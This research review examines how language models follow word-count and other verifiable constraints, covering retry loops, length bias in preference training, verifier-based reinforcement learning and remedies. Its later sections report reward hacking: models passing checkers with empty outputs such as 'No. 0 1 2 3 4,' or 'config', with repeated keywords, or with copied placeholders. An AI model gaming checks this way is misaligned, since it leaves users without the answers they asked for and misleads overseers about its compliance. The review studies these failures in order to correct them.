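Writing a draft first recovered the quality lost by using the markers, without extra calls to the model. The quality scores are rather erratic, though. For GPT-4.1 mini, two versions of the retry loop had nearly the same compliance but scored 3.74 and 6.30 for quality.

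Success after retries is weak evidence about the cause of the original failure, because retries can succeed by chance alone. A model that hits the target 9.7% of the time would do so at least once in 15 independent attempts about 78% of the time. A retry loop can therefore reach a 67% success rate without any improvement in the model's control of length.

These aids add different kinds of overhead. Countdown markers put a number before every word, which probably at least doubles the length of the output. A counter that reports at sentence ends adds much less text, but its pauses interrupt the batches in which providers process many requests together. Retries multiply the number of calls. Running code also takes several rounds, although Zhang and colleagues' method, with its worked examples, used 10% to 80% fewer output tokens than comparable reasoning models.

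In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, Park (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B review and correct its own answers. The model first checks for faults such as repetition, then checks each requirement separately and changes only the parts that need it. For length limits, a program counts the characters and the model only judges whether the count is within the range. The model counts list items itself, because the numbers are usually small.

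By the system's own scoring, 11,686 of 30,000 answers improved. Among those, GPT-4o mini preferred the revised version to the original 64% of the time. Quality stopped improving after about three rounds. When each requirement was checked separately, 97.3% of reviews produced a usable score, compared with 52.7% when one prompt covered them all. Park also reports better IFEval scores, but for a model trained on the revised answers, so they don't show how much review helps without retraining.

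### A 75-word limit and a missed style

Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used a retry loop with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to answer patients' questions from their hospital notes in at most 75 words. After a failure, the system named the error, showed the model its previous answer and asked for a correction. These are the shares of 470 test outputs that met all the length, citation and format requirements:

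| After attempt | Compliant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 2 | 72.8% |
| 3 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 91.1% |
| 5 | 98.1% |
| Final | 100% |

Word counts accounted for 94.9% of the errors. Most models in LIFEBench met upper limits easily, but the prompt for the candidate answers here set a narrow target just below the limit, 70 to 75 words. A lower target, such as 60 words, would probably have prevented many of the failures, though the answers would have lost some content.

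The first retry fixed only about a quarter of the failures, raising compliance from 64.3% to 72.8%. If every attempt had an independent 64.3% chance of success, 87% of the outputs would have complied by the second attempt. Some questions may have been harder to answer briefly, or the previous answer may have kept the model too close to its first wording. The model often failed again right after being told what was wrong, so a missing count doesn't fully explain these failures.

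The loop fixed the answers' length but not their style. *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, a blog post about the project, explains that the prompt also asked for plain language. On 20 development cases, the models' answers averaged 72.7 words and the clinicians' 73.5. But a readability formula put the models' answers at US school grade 13.9 and the clinicians' at 10.7. The models used longer words and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". The word limit doesn't explain this difference, since the clinicians wrote more readable answers of about the same length.

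The blog post points out that every word-count failure triggered a retry, but the loop could not detect failures of style. It argues that the system around the model deserves the credit for full compliance, and that the model's own result is its 64.3% on the first attempt.

Arvan and colleagues later tried splitting the work into three steps: an answer of any length, a rewrite in a clinician's style, and a final cut to 75 words. The average length stayed about the same and the reading grade fell to 12.5, closing less than half of the gap, but each answer took 9.5 times as long. They did not try adding the readability formula to the retry loop. A program can calculate a readability score as easily as a word count, though short words and sentences are only part of what makes an answer clear to a patient.

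## What training rewards teach models about length and exactness

Counters and retries help a trained model, but they don't show whether its training favoured the wrong length. There is good evidence that it often did. Preference training has tended to make answers longer regardless of what the user asked for, and the reward models in one study failed to identify which of two answers met a word limit. Rewarding the right length greatly reduces errors, but the models in the most thorough experiment still missed short targets by five to eight words on average.

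### How preference training made answers longer

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a language model that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this process in Llama 7B with three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

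Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the higher reward came from length. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

1 − |len / L − 1|,

where len is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a fixed target, 156 for WebGPT. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those from before training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. The judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, these were longer still but won only 48% of the time.

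Apart from a floor at zero, this formula is the same as the LARFT reward. But LARFT takes the target from the user's request, while Singhal and colleagues used the same target for every question in a dataset. Their training could therefore teach the model a habitual length, but it did not reward the model for connecting length with a number in the prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can produce the same bias without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that if the preferred answers are systematically longer, this training encourages longer answers. A variant called SimPO counters this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens in each answer instead of summing it.

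Benchmarks rewarded length too. In AlpacaEval, a language model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and developers could raise their scores by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, which allows the win rate to be estimated without the effect of length. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

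### Length bias in newer models

These results come from older models, but the problem persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a leading open reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

The extra length was unnecessary. Li and colleagues repeated the training but multiplied each reward by

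1 / (1 + 0.33 × ℓ / ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the length of the answer and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers to the same prompt. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The model then scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. This penalty doesn't teach a model to follow word limits, however. If a user asks for 1,000 words, it still favours the shorter answers.

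Newer reward models can also be biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. The correct answers were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to efforts to remove the older bias toward long answers from the training data.

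All five reward models, including the one Li and colleagues used, had some length-related bias. The two studies are compatible, because padding a finished solution differs from adding detail to a conversational answer, and a reward model may penalise one and favour the other. Preference training therefore pushes towards whatever length the reward model favours for that kind of question, which isn't always a longer one.

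### Rewards that do not depend on the limit

A reward model may not give a higher score to the answer that meets a word limit. In *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models based on Qwen and Llama on prompts that each contained a word limit. Both answers to each prompt dealt with the request, but only one met the limit. The reward models chose that answer about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

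The prompt had little influence on these reward models. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated prompt or the words "empty prompt", the models still preferred the same answer in more than 85% of cases. People had preferred the longer answer in about 60% of the pairs, so a model could predict their preferences fairly well just by favouring length.

This is the most direct evidence for an incentive gap. If an answer that meets the limit gets no higher a reward on average than one that misses it, training doesn't encourage the assistant to count. But Cai and colleagues trained these reward models themselves on a public dataset, and companies rarely publish the reward models they use to train their assistants.

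Training may fail to reward exactness because the model judging the responses can't count. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke only a rule that a program could check, QwQ chose correctly 31.5% of the time, while automatically written checking code did so 60.6% of the time. QwQ did particularly badly on length and keywords. Rewards from a judge like this would be unreliable even if it were told to enforce word limits.

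### Training examples that cap the length

Before preference training, models usually learn to imitate example answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that these examples can limit how much a model writes. They asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and all stopped at around 2,000.

To test whether the length of training examples limits the length of outputs, researchers trained GLM-4-9B three times, removing examples longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest outputs were then about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The 1,000-word cut removed only 2% of the examples and the 2,000-word cut only 0.1%, so a small number of long examples made a large difference.

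Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the 180,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o had written the long examples by planning each text and then producing it paragraph by paragraph. After this training, models could write more than 10,000 words in one response. Such a small addition is unlikely to have taught them to write long texts from scratch, so the earlier limit on length was probably a habit. A similar habit would explain why GPT-4o wrote about 1,400 words when LIFEBench asked for at least 8,192.

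In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues found that the LongWriter models, which were trained on long examples, tended to write too much when the limit was short. The training had apparently increased how much these models usually wrote without teaching them to control length precisely.

### Preference pairs that depend on the limit

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) changed preference training so that the length limit in the prompt could determine which answer was preferred. They first measured how often existing models exceeded a limit. For each prompt, they set the limit at the length of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large when no limit was given. The table shows how often answers exceeded this limit with and without it in the prompt.

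| Model | Too long, limit not stated | Too long, limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.6% | 7.0% |

The smallest model complied most often, so general ability doesn't explain the differences. Training probably does. The limit could still have affected GPT-4 Turbo's responses, because if a model's response lengths are centered on the limit, half of them will exceed it. Llama 3 8B's responses left more room, averaging 145 words to GPT-4 Turbo's 187.

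Yuan and colleagues built their training data by taking pairs of answers that people had already ranked and adding word limits to the prompts. If people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one, the longer answer still ranks higher under a 210-word limit, because both comply. Under a 150-word limit, the shorter answer ranks higher because the longer one breaks the limit. Since the ranking of the same two answers depends on the limit, a model can't learn this just by making all its answers shorter.

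Training Llama 2 70B on about 6,000 of these pairs, together with the original ones, reduced the share of answers that were too long to 7.1%. The share was 65.8% with ordinary DPO and 45.0% with a general penalty on length. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model only to imitate compliant answers, left 46.7% too long. The preference pairs may have worked so much better than fine-tuning because they also show the model what counts as a failure.

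The training also carried over to new limits. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, most fell below 50 words, a range that was rare in the training data. The ordinary DPO model then exceeded nearly all the limits, while the newly trained one exceeded fewer than 10%. In a similar experiment with Llama 3 8B, which tested IFEval's sentence limits on only 22 prompts, violations fell from 48.5% to 22.7%, even though its training used only word limits.

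This much transfer from so few pairs suggests that the models could already control length roughly. It doesn't show that they could count exactly, because a model can meet an upper limit by stopping early. In one example, a trained Llama 3 model wrote 12, 31 and 70 words for limits of 20, 40 and 80, staying eight to ten words under each limit.

Yuan and colleagues also found a weakness in length-controlled AlpacaEval, which corrects win rates for response length. A trained model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when they changed only the length limits they gave it. They argue that many prompts have no single right length, so it is better to specify a length than to correct for it afterwards.

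### Rewards from a checking program

Verifiers remove the need for ranked pairs. To train models with RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary requests from a public dataset and attached up to six constraints to each, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required word. A list of conflicts kept them from combining constraints that contradicted each other. Each type of constraint had its own verifier, and the reward for a response was the sum

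Σ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ,

where vᵢ shows whether the response meets constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ set how much that constraint counts. With equal weights, a response that meets two of three constraints earns two thirds of the maximum. A text of 31 sentences earns nothing for a limit of 30.

The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable. The constraints came from IFEval and a new set of 29 types, none of which appeared in IFBench. IFEval therefore tested types of constraint that the model had practised, and IFBench tested new ones. These are the results for a version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters:

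| Constraints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all (practised) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, length (practised) | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench, all (new) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, words (new) | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, sentences (new) | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, counting (new) | 45.3% | 53.1% |

Instruction following also clearly improved on types of instructions not practised in training, but counting improved least. IFBench is small, so the gain in counting may come from a few prompts.

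Two further experiments suggest that models need specific practice with length limits. When Pyatkin and colleagues left all length constraints out of the training, IFEval scores fell considerably, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or format barely changed them. They also trained models on numbers outside the test range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone. If the models had learned a fully general ability to count and stop, their results should have depended less on which numbers they had practised.

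The training method also matters. Using the same prompts and verifiers, the researchers built preference pairs from other models' responses and trained Tülu 3 on them with DPO. It scored 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 89.7% when trained with reinforcement learning. Each pair needed at least one response that met every constraint, and the five models that wrote the responses managed this only 6% to 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning could use the model's own attempts, including partial successes.

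Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2% on IFEval when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards started from the base model, so preference training was not needed first. Models trained this way also did well on new constraints, but they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which may have helped them check their drafts.

### Adding a judge for style and content

Most real instructions include requirements that a simple program can't check, such as a friendly tone. VERIF, the method of Peng and colleagues, checks length, format and keywords with code and everything else with a language model. The code and the model each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two. The training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints concern style or content.

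Peng and colleagues trained an early version of Tülu 3 with different parts of the reward removed. Before this training, the model met every constraint in 68.4% of IFEval's prompts.

| Reward | IFEval after training |
|---|---|
| Code for checkable rules, QwQ for the rest | 84.5% |
| QwQ for all rules | 81.7% |
| QwQ for style and content only | 76.2% |
| Code for checkable rules only | 74.7% |

Rewarding the model only for style and content raised its IFEval score by 7.8 points, even though a program can check every constraint in IFEval. The model received no reward for meeting a word limit in that version, so it must have learned something more general about following instructions. This supports the idea of an incentive gap for loose limits like those in IFEval. Using code to reward compliance with the checkable rules as well raised the score by another 8.3 points, so direct reward also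 helped.

The code-only result is surprisingly low, which Peng and colleagues suggest is because this reward left out most of what the prompts asked for. The QwQ-only result is surprisingly high given how badly QwQ checks length, perhaps because even an unreliable reward helps if it is right more often than wrong over many responses.

The researchers had also let the model answer each IFEval prompt 64 times before training it. Allowing 64 attempts instead of one raised the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer by more than 20 percentage points. They see this gap as untapped potential, since reinforcement learning can make good answers more frequent. For exact counts, though, one success in 64 attempts could easily be luck, as with retries.

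### Rewarding length and teaching the count

LARFT, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closest to separating the effect of the reward from the model's ability to count. It combines the length reward with training the model to count its own words. Each of its 8,732 training prompts specifies an exact length between 10 and 4,000 words.

For each prompt, the model writes four responses. Suppose the target is 100 words and the responses have 90, 95, 99 and 103 words. Their rewards are 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.97, whereas an exact-match check would give all four 0. LARFT subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about −1.6, −0.1, 1.1 and 0.5. Training then makes the 99-word response more probable and the 90-word response less probable.

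The same responses then serve as counting exercises. The model reads its own text and has to state how many words it contains, and a program supplies the correct answer. Even a response that missed its target is a valid exercise, because its actual length is known. The combined training objective is

loss = length loss + λ × counting loss,

with λ = 0.005 × (1 + cos(πt / T)), where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The weight on counting thus starts at 0.01 and falls smoothly to zero, leaving the last part of the training mostly to the length reward.

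Zhang and colleagues compared LARFT with training on the length reward alone. On LIFEBench, where they used only targets under 4,000 words, higher scores are better. The error columns show how many words the responses were from the target length on Lenctrl-Bench, where most targets are below 500 words.

| Model | LIFEBench, untrained | Reward only | LARFT | Error, untrained | Reward only | LARFT |
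|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 28.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The paper's main result is an average gain of 20.92 points over the untrained models. This is 4.59 points more than the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline, which used only the length reward, so that reward accounts for about 16.3 points, or nearly four fifths of the gain. The average oddly combines scores on LIFEBench and a long-text benchmark with the fall in the number of words missed, counting one word as one point. The reward accounts for about two thirds of the gain on LIFEBench alone and 84% on short texts.

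Practice at counting seems to help, since LIFEBench scores rose for all four models. But it may have helped by keeping responses varied rather than by improving counting. With the reward alone, the model's responses soon became less varied and its progress levelled off, while LARFT kept them more varied. Any additional task might have had some of this effect. To test this, a control could train the model on a different question about its own text, such as which word comes first, with the same weight in training. The weight also matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues kept it constant for Qwen2.5-7B, the LIFEBench score was 73.4, only 2.5 points above the score with the reward alone.

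Supervised fine-tuning on the same data made length control worse for short texts. Qwen2.5-7B's average error on them rose from 24.0 to 47.8 words, although its control of long texts improved slightly. Together with the results from LongWriter and from Yuan and colleagues, this is fairly strong evidence that imitating answers of the right length doesn't reliably teach a model to follow a requested length.

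Even LARFT did not make the models exact. Qwen2.5-7B's lengths on LIFEBench were still off by 10.8% on average, down from 31.0%. The training also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 82.5% to 74.5%, about as much as the length reward alone did.

### What the probes add

Zhang and colleagues also used their length probes to compare three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the untrained model, the model trained on the reward alone, and LARFT. They used 100 prompts with targets of 128 to 512 words. The probes worked best on LARFT at both the first and last tokens of the response. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to plan the length of its response and to keep better track of it.

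The result at the first token has a simpler explanation. The prompt includes the target length, and a trained model's response is usually close to it. A probe that only recovered the requested number would predict the trained model's length well and the untrained model's length poorly, even if training had not changed how either model represented length. To rule this out, the researchers could compare responses to prompts with the same target and test whether the probe predicts which ones are longer.

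At the last token, the probes could have relied largely on position. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether the model used what the probes detected.

### An existing ability or a new one

The large gain from the reward alone is consistent with the models already being able to estimate length, and the reward training them to use that estimate. All four models saw fewer than 9,000 different prompts, and reward rose quickly in the first 50 steps. On this explanation, the extra counting practice then made the estimate more precise.

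The same results could also mean that the models learned a new ability during training. Three passes through the prompts, with four responses to each prompt, come to about 105,000 responses, which could be enough to build a new skill. The training and the tests covered much the same range of lengths, so good scores don't show whether the models learned a general method. Experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues with different number ranges suggest that at least part of the skill depends on practice with similar numbers.

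Copying the untrained model's word count into the trained model would better distinguish these explanations. Researchers would first have to find activations that encode the number of words written so far, and confirm that changing them makes the trained model stop earlier or later. They could then run both models on the same partly written text and transfer the count. If the trained model still stopped close to its target, the untrained model's count was already good enough, and training had mainly taught the model to use it. If the trained model's errors returned to their size before training, training had improved the count itself.

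As a check, researchers could also copy the trained model's count into the untrained model. If the untrained model then became accurate, it could already use a count but had lacked a good one. This would only work if both models represented the count in the same way, which researchers could test first by copying counts between texts that both models already handle well.

Even if the original count proved good enough, this experiment would not show whether the incentive caused the errors. The untrained model might have been unable to use its count, or it might have learned to favour another length. Testing whether brief training on short limits carries over to much longer ones would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

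## When a response passes the checker and fails the request

When asked for an explanation that included exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the automatic check because it contains five numbers. Three language models rated how well it answered the request, giving it an average of 2.00 out of 10. Without the number requirement, DeepSeek wrote a proper explanation and scored 9.33. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Training small models to pass such checks raised their compliance by 18 percentage points but made their answers much worse.

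### High compliance and poor answers

IFBench adds a constraint to a real user's request, and its program checks only the constraint. Yoon and colleagues ran leading models on it and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the request, ignoring the constraint. Models that complied more often tended to give worse answers. All the models they compared with and without constraints did well on the plain requests, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the worse answers. Adding a constraint lowered quality, and the drop was largest for the models that complied most often.

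Some of this pattern would appear even if no model took shortcuts. A model that ignores the constraint can give its usual answer and keep its high rating, while one that complies has to write something less natural. Comparing versions of the same model is therefore more informative. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family, before and after RLVR. In all three, compliance rose and quality fell. The training also covered other tasks, so the instruction verifiers may not be the only cause.

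Public scores rarely show this trade-off. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports measure instruction following only by compliance on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 294 questions, each asked five times and scored by rules. It uses loose scoring, which does not check whether a response answers the request either. The company dropped IFBench from its main index in June 2026 but still runs it on new models. Grok 4.3's leading score is the share of its responses that passed, and some of those responses could be as empty as the one with five numbers.

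### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y a response. The probability of a response given both parts of the prompt is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so only the other two factors affect which response is best. A verifier is a good measure of p(c | y, x), which is high if the response meets the constraint. It doesn't measure p(y | x), the probability of the response given the request alone. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets the constraint perfectly but is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation.

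The rule is exact, but using p(y | x) to measure how well a response fits the request is an assumption. A model can give high probability to dull or repetitive text, and this mattered in training.

### Training on the check alone

To test the effect of the missing factor, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The configurations were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 with 8 billion. When the reward was the share of constraints met, average compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in every configuration, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

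In one example, the user asked for a Python function to be explained without using any word more than five times. The untrained model wrote a short explanation that passed the check and scored 7 out of 10, so the constraint did not prevent a good answer. After training, the model replied only "config", which also passed but scored 1. Across all five configurations, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points where responses passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 where they passed only afterwards.

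Compliance rose most and quality fell most on constraints about words, where responses also became much shorter. Several of IFBench's word rules are easy to satisfy with a short response. For example, a one-word response can't repeat a word or have neighbouring words that start with the same letter. Shorter responses may therefore explain part of the large gain that Pyatkin and colleagues achieved on such rules.

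Filler helps a response meet an exact word count, but shortening doesn't. The length reward in LARFT depends only on the number of words, so 100 copies of "the" would earn the full reward for a 100-word target. In a similar example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model was given a mathematics problem about the price of flowers and told to write at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times and include four other keywords. The response kept repeating the keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

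Reports of this behaviour go back to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes overoptimisation in RLVR and gives examples from prompts with constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues also found that when GPT-4.1 rated responses against the request alone, it gave higher ratings to those from before the training.

### CALIF

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), uses the original model to estimate the missing factor. It calculates the average log-likelihood of a response's tokens,

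ℓ = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | request, earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens and the request does not include the constraint. An average of −1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% per token, and −5.9 to about 0.3%.

Rewarding a high ℓ directly gave the model a new shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B wrote long, repetitive texts, which are easy to predict, and their quality was even lower than with the verifier alone. CALIF therefore rewards a range. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without the constraint. The likelihoods of these two responses, both calculated from the request alone, set the lower bound ℓ₀ and the upper bound ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is:

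| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | v |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1, if v is above 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Suppose the lower bound ℓ₀ is −1.6, the upper bound ℓ₁ is −1.2, and three responses meet every constraint. A response like "config", with a likelihood of −5, earns 1. A normal answer at −1.4 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.7 earns nothing. The lower bound discourages answers that fit the request less well than the original model's did. The upper bound assumes that constraints shouldn't make an answer more predictable. If ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁, no response gets the bonus, and those above ℓ₁ still earn nothing.

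A bonus of 0.1 is enough to distinguish between responses that all pass, because the training compares responses to the same prompt. Bonuses from 0.001 to 1 preserved quality in Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows this model's results under different rewards.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Compliance | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
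| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Across the five configurations, CALIF reached 34.64% compliance and a quality score of 4.59. On three other benchmarks, whose criteria cover content as well as form, it beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the verifier alone beat them in 14.

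CALIF raised compliance by 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 for the verifier alone. Some of the difference comes from passes like "config", which no user would want, but it is impossible to tell how much from the average scores. Yoon and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which gave up even more of the compliance gain. They used only the verifier reward, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. Qwen3-1.7B kept its quality of 3.98, but its compliance rose only to 23.0%.

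CALIF mostly preserves the quality a model already had. An average of 4.59 out of 10 is still poor, and the method relies on the original model answering plain requests well. It may also help less with constraints the model has never followed. In that case, an ordinary answer that breaks the constraint sets the lower bound, and a compliant answer may be too unusual to earn the bonus.

### Rewards that include the content

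Other remedies have a second model read the response. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model to the verifier. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. These are the results for Tülu 3 8B, with AlpacaEval 2 as the measure of general answer quality:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
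| Before RLVR for instructions | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Answers regained most of the lost quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. CALIF involved a similar trade-off, so much of what verifiers reward on IFBench may be hard to achieve without making answers worse, at least in models of this size.

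In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) judged intent more directly. In their example, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and a model can pass the format check by writing the placeholder "<<title>>". They had a language model work out what the user wanted and decide whether the response provided it. A response earned a reward only if it passed both this intent check and the ordinary checks.

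To measure reward hacking separately, the researchers wrote prompts that invited known tricks: copied placeholders, empty list entries, repeated letters or words, and copied section markers. These prompts did not affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to avoid detection. The intent check cut the share of responses that used a trick from 14.53% to 7.60%. With only scripts as verifiers, the share had peaked at 65.74%. A model trained without the intent check still scored 90.0% on IFEval, so that benchmark did not reveal the problem. However, the measure covers only tricks that the researchers anticipated, and it might miss a response such as "config".

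*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) makes the content part of the specification. Each task asks for a document with a given outline and sets requirements for particular sections. One section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, has to describe the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Following the outline counts for only 10% of the score. A language model judges the content. Training on these tasks greatly improved scores on new ones, while training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints barely did and often led to reward hacking.

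A judge also adds its own errors to the reward. Goldstein and colleagues' judge had an F1 score of 0.73 when compared with human annotators, where 1 would mean no false or missed passes. When Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a larger model as judge, quality was higher than with CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) and compliance was slightly lower (41.0% against 43.3%). The training judge used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation, which probably favoured the model trained with it.

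### How well the finding holds up

Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. Only GPT-5.6 Sol rated the trained models, and it was instructed to reward depth and creativity, so it may mark down answers that are short but adequate. It also rated each response against the request without the constraint, so if a user wants every third word in French, a response that does this may lose points for it. Both problems could inflate the average loss, although "config" and "No. 0 1 2 3 4," are poor responses regardless.

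A few constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand for conflicts between request and constraint, yet three of IFBench's 58 constraint types only have the model copy text, and two of those explicitly tell it not to answer the request. If the types are equally common, these three make up about 5% of the prompts. Even if quality on all of those prompts fell from 4.5 to 1, that would account for only about 0.2 points of the 1.55-point drop in the average.

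The training data have the same flaw, and it could matter more there. Three of the 29 constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training require the model to copy the prompt instead of following it. Yoon and colleagues drew on this set, so their models may have learned, partly from such examples, that ignoring a request is rewarded. Repeating the training without those examples would test this.

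Constraints can also make a model fail a problem when an answer that satisfies them is certain to exist. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved, turned features of its own solution into five constraints, such as its length or a keyword, and gave it the same problems with those constraints added. They scored the responses with known answers and program tests, so the results do not depend on anyone's opinion of quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% on average, but GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had solved before.

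Some of these failures are chance, because a model that solves a problem once may fail the next time. Qi and colleagues also gave six models longer paraphrases of the mathematics problems with no added constraints. The models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of these, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with constraints, so the constraints lowered each model's accuracy by 2.9 to 8.0 percentage points. Adding rules to a task does make it harder, but the effect here is small compared with the damage from training on a verifier alone.

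The most serious limitation is that the trained models were small, with no more than 8 billion parameters, and the effect varied even among them. After verifier-only training, the share of fully successful responses on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, fell from 18.1% to 12.4% for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning but rose from 41.1% to 44.6% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Larger models may therefore lose less. DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers show that a leading model can produce the same kind of response, but the comparison of leading models can't show how much of their lower quality is due to training on verifiers.

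### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves that one text satisfies one rule, as the program defines it. Staying under an upper limit is weak evidence that the model can control its length, but hitting exactly 300 words is stronger evidence because it is hard to do by luck. If the 300-word text is also a good answer, the model didn't reach the count with filler, and the pass is strong evidence that it can control its length with whatever aids it had.

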